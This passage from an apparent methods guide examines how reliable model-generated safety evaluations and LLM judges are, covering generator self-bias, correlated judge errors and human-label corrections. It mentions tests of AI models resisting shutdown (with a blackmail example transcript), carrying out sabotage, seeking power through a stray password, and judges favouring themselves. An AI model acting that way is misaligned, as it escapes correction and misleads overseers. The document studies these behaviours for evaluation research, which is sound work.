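3. **Rollout.** A model holds a conversation with the target model, playing the user and simulating the tools, and adapts to what the target model does.
4. **Judgment.** A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score 7 or more. The generator works in the first three stages. The first depends on how it interprets the property, the second on which situations it tends to choose, and the third on how it draws out the behaviour.

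Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: going along with a user's delusions, carrying out sabotage when instructed, resisting shutdown or replacement, and favouring themselves when acting as a neutral judge. They generated three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, and the rates of each behaviour mostly differed little between suites. These are regenerated test sets, and fairly demanding ones, because both the scenarios and the course of the conversations could change.

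Part of the stability comes from averaging. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, the ones with middling scores varied a lot between runs, because small differences in the conversation could change the target model's behaviour. Such differences tend to cancel out over 100 conversations. The suites also had much in common. Claude Opus 4.1 carried out every stage of each suite, and all the suites used the same description of the behaviour and the same example transcripts. The example for self-preservation was a transcript involving blackmail. Gupta and colleagues advise citing any Bloom result with its full configuration.

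They also swapped the models, which is the more informative experiment. For the ideation stage, they asked four models to write 100 scenarios each for a test of political bias, and repeated this three times. All four covered much the same range of topics, so comparing only the topics would have missed how the questions differed in type and slant. Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions that asked for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly asked about policy. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a Democratic slant, Kimi K2 wrote the most with a conservative one, and GPT-5's were almost all neutral.

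This experiment compared the scenarios but did not measure how target models would score on them. The scores could differ, because a model that leans to one side when a user baits it may look balanced on GPT-5's neutral questions.

Gupta and colleagues did compare scores for the rollout stage. They took 50 scenarios that Opus 4.1 had written for each of three odd behaviours and had four models conduct the conversations, with Opus 4.1 always as the judge. The target models were an ordinary model and a copy instructed to show the behaviour. For one behaviour, growing increasingly cheerful as a conversation goes on, the average scores of the two targets differed by about 1 point out of 10 when GPT-5 conducted the conversations, compared with about 6 points for the other conductors. A developer who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the instructed copy was hardly unusual. However, Gupta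 and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5 was the best at simulating complex technical environments.

Even a change of settings can alter how models rank. One test ranked four Claude models by self-preference under different settings. Agreement between the rankings was measured with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if every condition gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It was 0.66 across different numbers of example transcripts and 0.63 across conversation lengths, but only 0.38 across levels of reasoning effort in the evaluating model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the least self-preference in nearly every condition, while the order of the other three shifted. The claim that Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four is therefore much better supported than a full ranking would be.

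Bloom also reproduced the ranking of these four models from an earlier test, which Anthropic had published with Sonnet 4.5. As in the 2024 audit, some of the agreement comes from the setup, because the researchers gave Bloom four example transcripts in the style of the earlier test, where the target model sees several pieces of work, one labelled as its own, and picks the best. Without examples, Opus 4.1 tended to write different questions, such as one with three anonymous research abstracts, one of which describes a training method similar to Claude's, and the rates of self-preference were much lower. Both are reasonable tests of self-preference, but the first measures whether a model favours work that carries its name, and the second whether it favours work that resembles its own.

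### Models that take their own tests

In much of the Bloom study, a Claude model wrote and judged tests for other Claude models, which leaves open whether a model's questions favour the model that wrote them.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write questions with answer keys and then take one another's tests. Some generators write harder questions than others, so they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. They then subtracted the same ratio for a human-written test:

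$$\text{self-bias} = \frac{\text{accuracy on own test}}{\text{reference average on that test}} - \frac{\text{accuracy on human test}}{\text{reference average on that test}}$$

The average self-bias was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a self-bias of 0.103 equals about 6 percentage points. The baseline is imperfect because some models seem to have seen the human-written questions during training.

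To find the causes, Yuan and colleagues changed one factor at a time. They had each model paraphrase human-written questions (to isolate style), kept a model's questions but had another model reword and answer them (to isolate subject matter), and had each model write the answer key for human-written questions. Wrong answers in the key were the main cause, accounting for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and its wrong answer is then marked correct.

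This makes the headline figures a poor guide to many safety evaluations. When a separate judge reads the answers, as in the developer's test, the generator doesn't write an answer key that could contain errors. Multiple-choice tests like those of 2022 are an exception, because the generator often marks which option counts as power-seeking. The effects of style and subject matter add up to only 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding.

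The study also supports the earlier algebra, in which adding test sets from one generator barely improves validity but adding generators can improve it a lot. When Yuan and colleagues simply pooled several generators' questions, increasing the number of questions per subject from 50 to 200 left the self-bias at 0.021. Increasing the number of generators from three to seven, with the same total number of questions, reduced it from 0.031 to 0.008. Dilution explains most of this reduction, because a model's own questions fall from a third of the test to a seventh, which alone would lower the self-bias to about 0.013.

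Xu and colleagues found that self-bias, a model's tendency to favor itself, can change which model ranks first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages with little training data, and all three models translated them into English. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, it ranked itself first. On average, each model placed itself at about 1.2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), while the other two placed it between 1.5 and 1.8.

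To separate writing from judging, they also used an independent translation metric to score the same kind of test. With that metric as the judge, writing the texts gave Gemini an advantage of 0.12 of a rank, GPT-4.1 0.24 and Claude 0.09. When the same model both wrote the texts and judged the test, the advantages were 0.26, 0.29 and 0.55. So most of GPT-4.1's advantage came with writing the test, and most of Claude's with judging it.

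Keeping only the most varied quarter of each model's texts reduced the advantage a model got from writing them, and for Claude the advantage disappeared. Language mattered even more, with little self-bias when the models wrote the texts in English. On general chatbot questions in English and Korean, Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias, although GPT-4.1 still favoured itself by about 0.2 of a rank. Most safety evaluations are in English, so writing the questions seems fairly unlikely to give a model a large advantage in them.

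### Agreement between generated and human questions

Several comparisons with human-written tests have been more favorable to generated tests than the evidence so far. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) took 12 datasets of human-written questions about passages of text and had language models write new multiple-choice questions about the same passages. With five generators pooled, target models' accuracy on the human-written and generated questions correlated at 0.74, and the models' rankings correlated at 0.91. For open-ended questions, the ranking correlation was lower, at 0.61.

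Some of the agreement again comes from the shared passages, which determine what the questions are about. In a more convincing second experiment, Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from free textbooks in six subjects and compared models' results with their results on the same subjects in MMLU-Pro, a language model exam whose questions did not come from those textbooks. Accuracy on the two sets correlated at 0.78, and model rankings at 0.83.

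The generators behind these averages differed widely. Accuracy on Llama 4 Maverick's multiple-choice questions had a correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on human-written questions, compared with 0.28 for GPT-4.1 mini's. GPT-4.1 mini wrote such long and detailed questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%, probably because the details hinted at the answer. If someone had regenerated this test with GPT-4.1 mini, the scores would have agreed almost perfectly because they would have been close to 100% each time.

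*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) found the same problem in questions that people liked. The study used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two reading tests, DROP and CondaQA, which tests understanding of negation. Sixteen language researchers compared the versions without knowing which was which. They often preferred the generated ones because they followed the guidelines more closely, but the generated ones were also easier. On DROP, five target models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, and their ranking stayed the same. On CondaQA, the gains ranged from less than 1 point to 14, and GPT-4o went from last place to first. GPT-4 Turbo gained only 3 points on CondaQA, so an advantage on its own questions doesn't seem to be the reason.

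A question in a test of power-seeking is easy when the safe answer is obvious. All 300 of the developer's questions could be relevant, clearly written and correctly labelled, and still be too easy to show how the model behaves when taking extra access looks reasonable. Reviewers who check only for relevance and correct labels would approve them all.

Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested whether models stick to a normally safe action after an update to the scenario makes it harmful, such as waiting while a malicious program encrypts a company's files. On average, models that first chose the normally safe action stuck to it 32% of the time. Human reviewers checked a sample of the altered scenarios and judged 94.3% of them valid. This is good evidence about the individual scenarios, but it doesn't show whether models would have stuck to the normally safe action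 at a similar rate in another writer's scenarios.

### Crossing generators with target models

The best way to measure a generator's influence is a crossed design, in which several generators each write a test set and every target model answers all of them. Suppose the developer asks three AI models, A, B and C, to write questions from the same instructions. Model A is the generator from the running example. The target models are A, B, C and the developer's new model, D. The table gives invented percentages of power-seeking answers.

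| Target model | A's questions | B's questions | C's questions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| C | 11 | 16 | 12 | 13 |
| D | 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Mean | 6 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

A generator's main effect is its column mean minus the overall mean. It is 6 − 9 = −3 points for A, +2 for B and +1 for C, so A's questions draw fewer power-seeking answers than B's or C's. If the developer releases only models that score below 5%, D passes on A's questions and fails on B's and C's.

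The generator-by-model interaction is what remains of a score after allowing for the target model's average and the generator's average:

$$I_{mg} = y_{mg} - \bar{y}_{m} - \bar{y}_{g} + \bar{y}$$

Here $y_{mg}$ is the score of model $m$ on generator $g$'s questions, $\bar{y}_m$ and $\bar{y}_g$ are the row and column means, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall mean. For model A on its own questions, the interaction is 2 − 7 − 6 + 9 = −2. For D it is zero in every column, so D's low score of 4% on A's questions is due only to those questions drawing fewer power-seeking answers in general.

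The self-advantage takes one more step. The obvious calculation compares a model's score on its own questions with its average on the others'. This gives 2 − 9.5 = −7.5 for A, 0 for B and −1.5 for C, as if A's questions flattered A enormously and B's did not flatter B at all. But the three sets also differ for a model that wrote none of them. D scores 4.5 points lower on A's questions than on the other two sets, 3 points higher on B's, and 1.5 points higher on C's. Subtracting D's difference from each model's own difference gives

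$$-7.5 - (-4.5) = -3, \qquad 0 - 3 = -3, \qquad -1.5 - 1.5 = -3$$

All three models therefore have the same self-advantage, and look 3 points safer on their own questions than they otherwise would. (The interaction of −2 understates this, because A's low score on its own questions also pulls down A's average.)

Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench*, tested real models in a crossed design, using exam questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. In the English computer science exam, with eight generators and 12 target models, GPT models scored 2.6 points higher on questions from their own family than on others. Qwen models scored 3.1 points lower and Claude models 9.1 points lower. For the other five families, the difference was less than 2 points. Zheng and colleagues warn that such a gap may only mean that a family writes harder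 questions, and their figures for difficulty fit this explanation. Qwen and Claude wrote the two hardest sets, with average scores about 4 and 3 points below the average for the other generators' sets. Adjusting for this difference in difficulty turns Qwen's disadvantage into an advantage of about 1 point and reduces Claude's disadvantage to about 6. This correction is rough because the averages include the models' scores on their own questions.

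A crossed design needs many questions. With 300 per set, the standard error of each self-advantage in the invented table is between 2 and 3 points, so the developer couldn't distinguish a 3-point advantage from zero. With 3,000 per set, it falls below 1 point. Using several comparison models instead of only D also helps. Each generator should write at least two sets, because with one the developer can't tell an interaction from the peculiarities of a single batch. Adding target models requires little extra writing, because they all answer the same questions.

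People should write at least one set, since generators from different companies may share tendencies. *Pressure Reveals Character (2026)* combines scenarios from Bloom, from Petri (Anthropic's tool for open-ended probing of models), and from people who wrote them by hand based on documented incidents. People also reviewed all the machine-generated scenarios. Mixing sources keeps any one generator from dominating the result. It is better to report a score for each source, because a single pooled score would hide disagreement between them.

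In the invented example, the developer would report that D gave power-seeking answers to 4% of A's questions, 9% of B's and 8% of C's. The next step is to read the three sets of questions side by side. The 4% deserves less weight if A's questions are obvious traps, and the higher figures deserve less weight if ordinary requests for permission count as power-seeking in B's and C's sets.

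## Changing the judge

Even if the generator changes, the same judge scores every answer. If that judge tends to misread a certain kind of answer, it will do so in every test set.

Two numbers describe a judge that labels answers as power-seeking or harmless. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of power-seeking answers that it flags, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true rate of power-seeking answers is $\theta$, the judge will on average report a rate of

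$$p = \theta\,q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Suppose the developer's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. If 3% of the answers are really power-seeking, the judge would flag 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.02, or 4.3%, of all answers, and nearly half of those flags would be false alarms. With a specificity of 95.7%, it would flag 4.3% of the answers from a model that never seeks power. In both cases, further test sets would also give about 4.3%.

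### Repetition, agreement and accuracy

A developer can check whether a judge gives the same verdict twice, whether other judges agree, and whether the verdict matches a sound outside standard, such as careful human labels. A judge that passes the first two checks can still fail the third.

Gupta and colleagues tested how consistently judges score the same transcript. They had each judge score 50 Bloom transcripts five times each, without allowing stored replies. The Claude models, especially Sonnet 4, almost never changed a score. GPT-5's scores varied much more, especially in tests of self-preservation and unfaithful reasoning. Because Bloom counts the transcripts that score 7 or more, an inconsistent judge can move a borderline transcript in or out of the count.

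Agreement is harder to read than it looks, because most answers in a safety test are harmless. Two judges that each flag 4% of answers at random will agree on 92% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between two or more sets of labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges rate the same answers in six languages. On the safety of advice in fields such as finance, the judge Command-A agreed with itself across languages 98.7% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09, because it gave nearly every answer the same label. On violence, crime and similar topics, four of the six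 judges had an alpha of 0.75 or more.

Two judges can also report nearly the same rate while flagging different answers. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), judges from two companies scored the same 250 answers and found 21 and 19 of them unsafe. They agreed on 95.2%, with a kappa of 0.67. These figures imply that both judges flagged 14 answers and disagreed on another 12.

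### The effective number of judges

A panel of judges from different companies seems an obvious improvement, since a majority vote should outvote the mistakes of any one member. How much it helps depends on how often the members make the same mistakes. If $k$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $r$, the variance of the panel's average error is

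$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)\,r\bigr)$$

The bracket is the same factor that widened the interval when several questions came from one source. Independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, Kohli had labels from 100 people and took the majority label as correct. The judges' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, which gives

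$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/r$, so no number of judges with this correlation can be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, hardly better than the best single judge, at 71.8%, and far below the roughly 94% that Kohli calculated for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456.

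Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but ambiguous questions do not seem to fully explain why the judges failed together. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 judges.

The deficit also appears in other tasks. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) made ten judges by giving five open-weight models two prompts each, then had the judges choose the better of two answers. The ten were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges on the main dataset and 2.89 on a safety dataset. On the main dataset, errors were no more alike among judges that shared a prompt style than among those that did not, and judges from the same model family had slightly less similar errors than judges from different families. The errors of two copies of one judge that differed only in their training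 seed, which sets the random choices made in training, correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. Adding the second copy to a panel raised the panel's effective size by 0.11 judges.

Better judges did not solve the problem either. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on the main dataset, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. A different kind of model may also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with a classifier that returns only probabilities. When the classifier was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if their errors were independent.

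Some evidence does support using a panel of judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions in online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every single judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and at 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Hossain and colleagues also found that errors were more similar within families on one of their other datasets. A panel is therefore a sensible choice for someone who does not know which judge is best, and it should preferably vary the model families rather than the prompts.

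Effective size alone is not a good basis for choosing a panel, though. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open-weight judges to six leading ones, the effective size rose from 1.88 to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the 93.3% for the three-judge panel with an effective size of 1.41.

Treating each vote as a separate observation is also a mistake. Ten judges who vote on 100 items produce 1,000 votes, but there are still only 100 items. In up to 28% of comparisons between two sets of answers, a test that counted every vote found a significant difference, but a test that counted items did not.

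### Judges that resemble the target model

The correlation between judges is part of a wider pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. The finding about accurate models fits the high correlation among the three leading judges, and suggests that judges' errors could become more correlated as models improve.

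Judges also share errors with the models they judge. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, this method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge because it counted shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the judge's answer was wrong. Accuracy was often inflated most for models from the judge's own company.

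Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that judges favour models similar to themselves, so the common precaution of leaving the judge itself out of the comparison is not enough. They had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key, and measured each model's similarity to each judge by how far their answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions agreed beyond chance. Every judge tended to give higher marks to more similar models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers of its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice versions, by 51% to 41%. Part of the overall pattern arises because capable models resemble capable judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between marks and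 similarity was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

These judges were marking exam answers, so they could miss a mistake if they lacked the same knowledge as the target model. In a test of power-seeking, the judge needs no facts that the target model lacks, so the effect may be smaller. It could still arise if both models had learnt to treat using a stray password as ordinary administration. The reversal in Fogliato and colleagues' audit, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each rated its own conversations as more honest than the other's, is at least consistent with this.

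### What 40 transcripts can support

None of these problems is visible in the judges' scores alone, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. Each judge's score is the real quality of an answer plus an error. If the real quality of some answers is higher by any amount, and every judge's error on them is lower by the same amount, the scores stay exactly the same. Detecting an error that all the judges share therefore takes outside information, usually human labels.

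Bloom's developers, Gupta and colleagues, did collect such labels. They labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The rank correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, the judge in most of their experiments, and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus and the human labellers agreed most on transcripts with very low or very high scores. In the few cases where one side gave a high score and the other a low one, Gupta and colleagues found no systematic error and attributed the disagreements to things like heavy jargon and borderline behaviour.

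With 40 transcripts, the approximate 95% intervals are 0.72 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.86 and 0.54 to 0.87 for the correlation of 0.75. This is good evidence that Opus 4.1 can tell strong cases from weak ones across a mixture of behaviours. It is much weaker evidence that Opus is a better judge than Sonnet, particularly because Gupta and colleagues had refined the judging prompts by looking at these two models' mistakes. Each behaviour has only three or four transcripts on average, which is too few to validate the judge for a single behaviour such as self-preservation.

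Gupta and colleagues picked transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than in a test where nearly every transcript scores 1 or 2. The correlation also would not reveal whether a judge scored every transcript two points too high, an error that would push many of them over the threshold of 7.

Trusting a rate requires knowing the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and 40 labels are too few to estimate either precisely. Suppose that 15 of 40 transcripts show the behaviour and that the judge labels all 40 correctly. By the 95% Wilson interval, its sensitivity could still be as low as 80% and its specificity as low as 87%. A specificity of 87% means a false-alarm rate of 13%, which is three times the developer's score.

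### Correcting a rate with human labels

The judge flagged 39 of the developer's 900 answers. A reasonable plan is to have people label all 39, plus 200 picked at random from the 861 that the judge passed. The labellers should not see the judge's verdicts. The form used in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) showed labellers the verdicts, so their close match with the judge could partly reflect labellers following the judge.

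Suppose the labellers confirm 24 of the 39 flagged answers and find one power-seeking answer among the 200. Scaled up from 200 to 861, that one answer stands for about 4.3 that the judge missed. The estimated total is 28.3 power-seeking answers out of 900, or 3.1%. The judge's sensitivity is then 24/28.3, or 85%, and its specificity is 98.3%. (Scaling up is essential. Within the labelled sample the judge caught 24 of 25, which looks like a sensitivity of 96%, but only because the sample contains every flagged answer and less than a quarter of the rest.)

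To score a new test set for the same target model without labelling it all over again, the developer can reuse these error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, which solves the equation at the start of this section for the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

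With the developer's numbers it gives 3.1% again.

The corrected figure needs a wider interval than the raw one because the error rates are themselves estimates. One power-seeking answer in 200 is compatible with a rate of 0.1% to 2.8% among the passed answers, or up to 24 missed ones. The true rate for these 900 answers could therefore be between about 2.8% and 5.3%, and the choice of questions adds further uncertainty. If the developer releases only models that score below 5%, the most useful next step is to label more of the answers the judge passed.

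The correction breaks down with very few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied it to a set with only three labels of one class, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to choose between voting rules. If 4% of the answers in a test are power-seeking, a random sample of 100 would include about four of them, enough to identify a very poor judge but too few to estimate how many power-seeking answers it misses.

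The developer should also estimate the judge's error rates separately for each target model, as Kim and colleagues advise. In one comparison in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates increased that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

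This happened because the judge marked Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The correction divides by this number, so a poor judge magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. A different method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases instead of looking for the estimator that gives the most favourable result.

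If there are several judges, people should label some of the answers on which all of them agree, because labelling only the disputed answers would miss the errors that all the judges share. These shared errors may also have a pattern that could help developers fix them. In Kohli's study, wrong verdicts of "contradiction" made up 51% of the errors on the items that every judge got wrong, although contradictions were only 16.5% of the correct labels. A developer who found that all the judges were flagging polite requests for permission could rewrite the scoring rules and then test the new rules on freshly labelled answers.

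### When people disagree about the labels

All of this treats the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues say they assume that labellers either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. This assumption is often optimistic for power-seeking. If an assistant asks for access to a folder it might need next week, two careful people may well label the answer differently.

When a label is wrong, every accurate judge disagrees with it, so the judges appear to share an error. Afrin and Shihab show that unrelated noise in the labels looks exactly like an error common to all the judges. They propose measuring the judges' errors against two outside standards whose own errors are independent, then calculating the covariance between the two sets of measured errors, which cancels out the label noise. Two groups of labellers could supply these standards, as long as they do not share a misunderstanding,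 such as one that comes from their instructions.

A simpler check is to compare how well the judges agree with people to how well people agree with one another. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with a measure that, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On essays by learners of English, the judges agreed with one another at 0.38 and with the human labels at only 0.18, while the human raters agreed with one another at 0.50, so the judges clearly fell short. On single turns of dialogue, the judges agreed with one another at 0.57 and with the labels at 0.39, but the human raters agreed with one another at only 0.36, so the low agreement with the labels may be due as much to the labels as to the judges. They also report results separately for items on which the raters were unanimous and those on which they were split. For the developer, the judge's error rate on the unanimous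 items is the fairest measure of its clear mistakes.

Some disagreements are about the definition, and more labels won't settle those. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers about financial and similar advice as unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice at all. The other judges mostly disagreed. Both positions are defensible, and a majority vote would hide the choice between them. The developer can write down each reasonable definition, have people label the same answers under each, and report both rates. If the rate is 3% when requests for extra access don't count as power-seeking and 7% when they do, the model meets a 5% release limit only under the first definition, so someone has to decide whether those requests count before applying the limit.

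## Changing the answer format and the wording

Even with a settled definition and a well-checked judge, the developer's test sets can share a bias that comes from how the questions are written. Suppose each question ends with two options, one to use the stray password and one to leave it alone. A model that would otherwise have used the password may leave it alone when it sees that option listed. Every test set in this format would then make the model look safer than it is. Wording can have the same effect. If the power-seeking option nearly always contains the word "unauthorised", a model that has learnt to avoid that word will score well on any number of new sets with the same pattern.

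To test for such an effect, the developer can write each scenario in two versions that differ only in the suspect feature. For the verbal cue, one version might offer "unauthorised access" and the other "logging in as administrator". For the format, one version has the two options and the other simply asks what the assistant does next. Say the model gives power-seeking answers to 12 of 300 scenarios with options and to 33 without them. Nine scenarios draw such an answer in both versions, 3 only with options and 24 only without. The difference is (24 − 3)/300, or 7 percentage points. With $b$ and $c$ for the two kinds of disagreement and $n$ for the number of scenarios, its standard error is

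$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} = \frac{\sqrt{24 + 3 - 21^2/300}}{300} \approx 0.017$$

which gives a 95% interval from about 3.7 to 10.3 points. Two unrelated sets of 300 scenarios would give a wider one.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions

The main experiment in David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested six leading models on four benchmarks, with 60,112 scored evaluations. The benchmarks were BBQ (social bias), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), a set of sycophancy questions from Anthropic's 2022 model-written collection, and a mixture of XSTest and OR-Bench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that resemble them. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and assemble an answer.

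Two of the scaffolds lowered the pooled safety score by only 0.8 points, while the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, has separate calls to the model work on them, and merges the results. The splitting step usually lost the answer options, so the drop doesn't by itself show that models become less safe when they work piecemeal. Gringras found signs of options in 75 of 150 inputs to that step, and in no more than 5 of the inputs to any of the calls that worked on the parts. Restoring the options helped a great deal in some cases. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 189 of 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions safely when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Llama 4's score didn't recover at all, so lost options can't be the whole explanation.

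In a smaller follow-up study, five of the models answered 220 items in both formats, for 4,400 answers in all. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers, with two knowledge tests for comparison.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
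| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The format also changed which model scored best. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, while Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in the open format. With 70 sycophancy questions, either 15-point lead is fairly uncertain, but a 30-point swing is less likely to be chance. The ranking possibly changed because a multiple-choice question shows the model the flattering answer, whereas in the open format the model has to come up with it. Rankings on knowledge tests shift too. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that several chat-optimised commercial models rose in the rankings when models had to write their own answers, while some open-weight models fell markedly.

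Gringras scored the two formats differently. A program read the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones. The gaps may therefore reflect the scoring as well as the format, and a lenient judge could produce them even if the models behaved the same way in both. The questions about AI were a partial control, since the same judge model graded them and the gap was close to zero. But there were only ten, so the interval runs from −16 to +15 points, and the judge had separate instructions for each benchmark. It would be a better check to have the same people label a sample of answers from both formats. The study also leaves open whether tests of power-seeking or deception show gaps of this size.

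### Keywords and stray letters

An earlier version of the study detected refusals with a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. Its classifications of 11,622 answers agreed poorly with the AI judge's (kappa 0.35), and relying on them would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, DeepSeek appeared to soften by 14.2 points on borderline requests, but the judge's scoring showed a change of 3.6 points in the other direction. The rate at which intermediate steps appeared to leak information was 39.3% by keywords but 4.4% by the judge. Only a drop in needless refusals under map-reduce was about the same, at 15.3 points by keywords and 13.7 by the judge.

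Scoring errors can also occur when a program extracts the answer letter from a response. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, the program searched for a single capital letter and sometimes matched the pronoun "I". Two products' scores differed by 48 points with this bug and by 15 after a correction. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers next to their scores. This check is worth doing separately for each format.

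### What the wide interval means

The study's composite score, an average over the four benchmarks, had a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Gringras treated scaffolds and benchmarks as random facets but did not include answer format as a facet in this analysis.

The interval is wide mainly because the calculation covers only five models, as Gemini had no usable sycophancy data. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap samples drew five models at random from these five, with repeats, so one model could make up most of a sample. The estimate also varies a lot with the data and method used. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. The interval contains zero in each case.

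The data are compatible with a composite that is useless for telling models apart and with one that is very good at it, so they neither prove the composite unreliable nor support a rule such as "release any model above 80". They are also not evidence against the score on any single benchmark. The largest variance component, about 59% of the random variance, came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another, as one would expect if resistance to flattery and freedom from social bias are different properties. More benchmarks would help somewhat, and Gringras projects a coefficient of 0.51 with twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds. Narrowing the interval would mostly require more models.

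### Two confounds in one template

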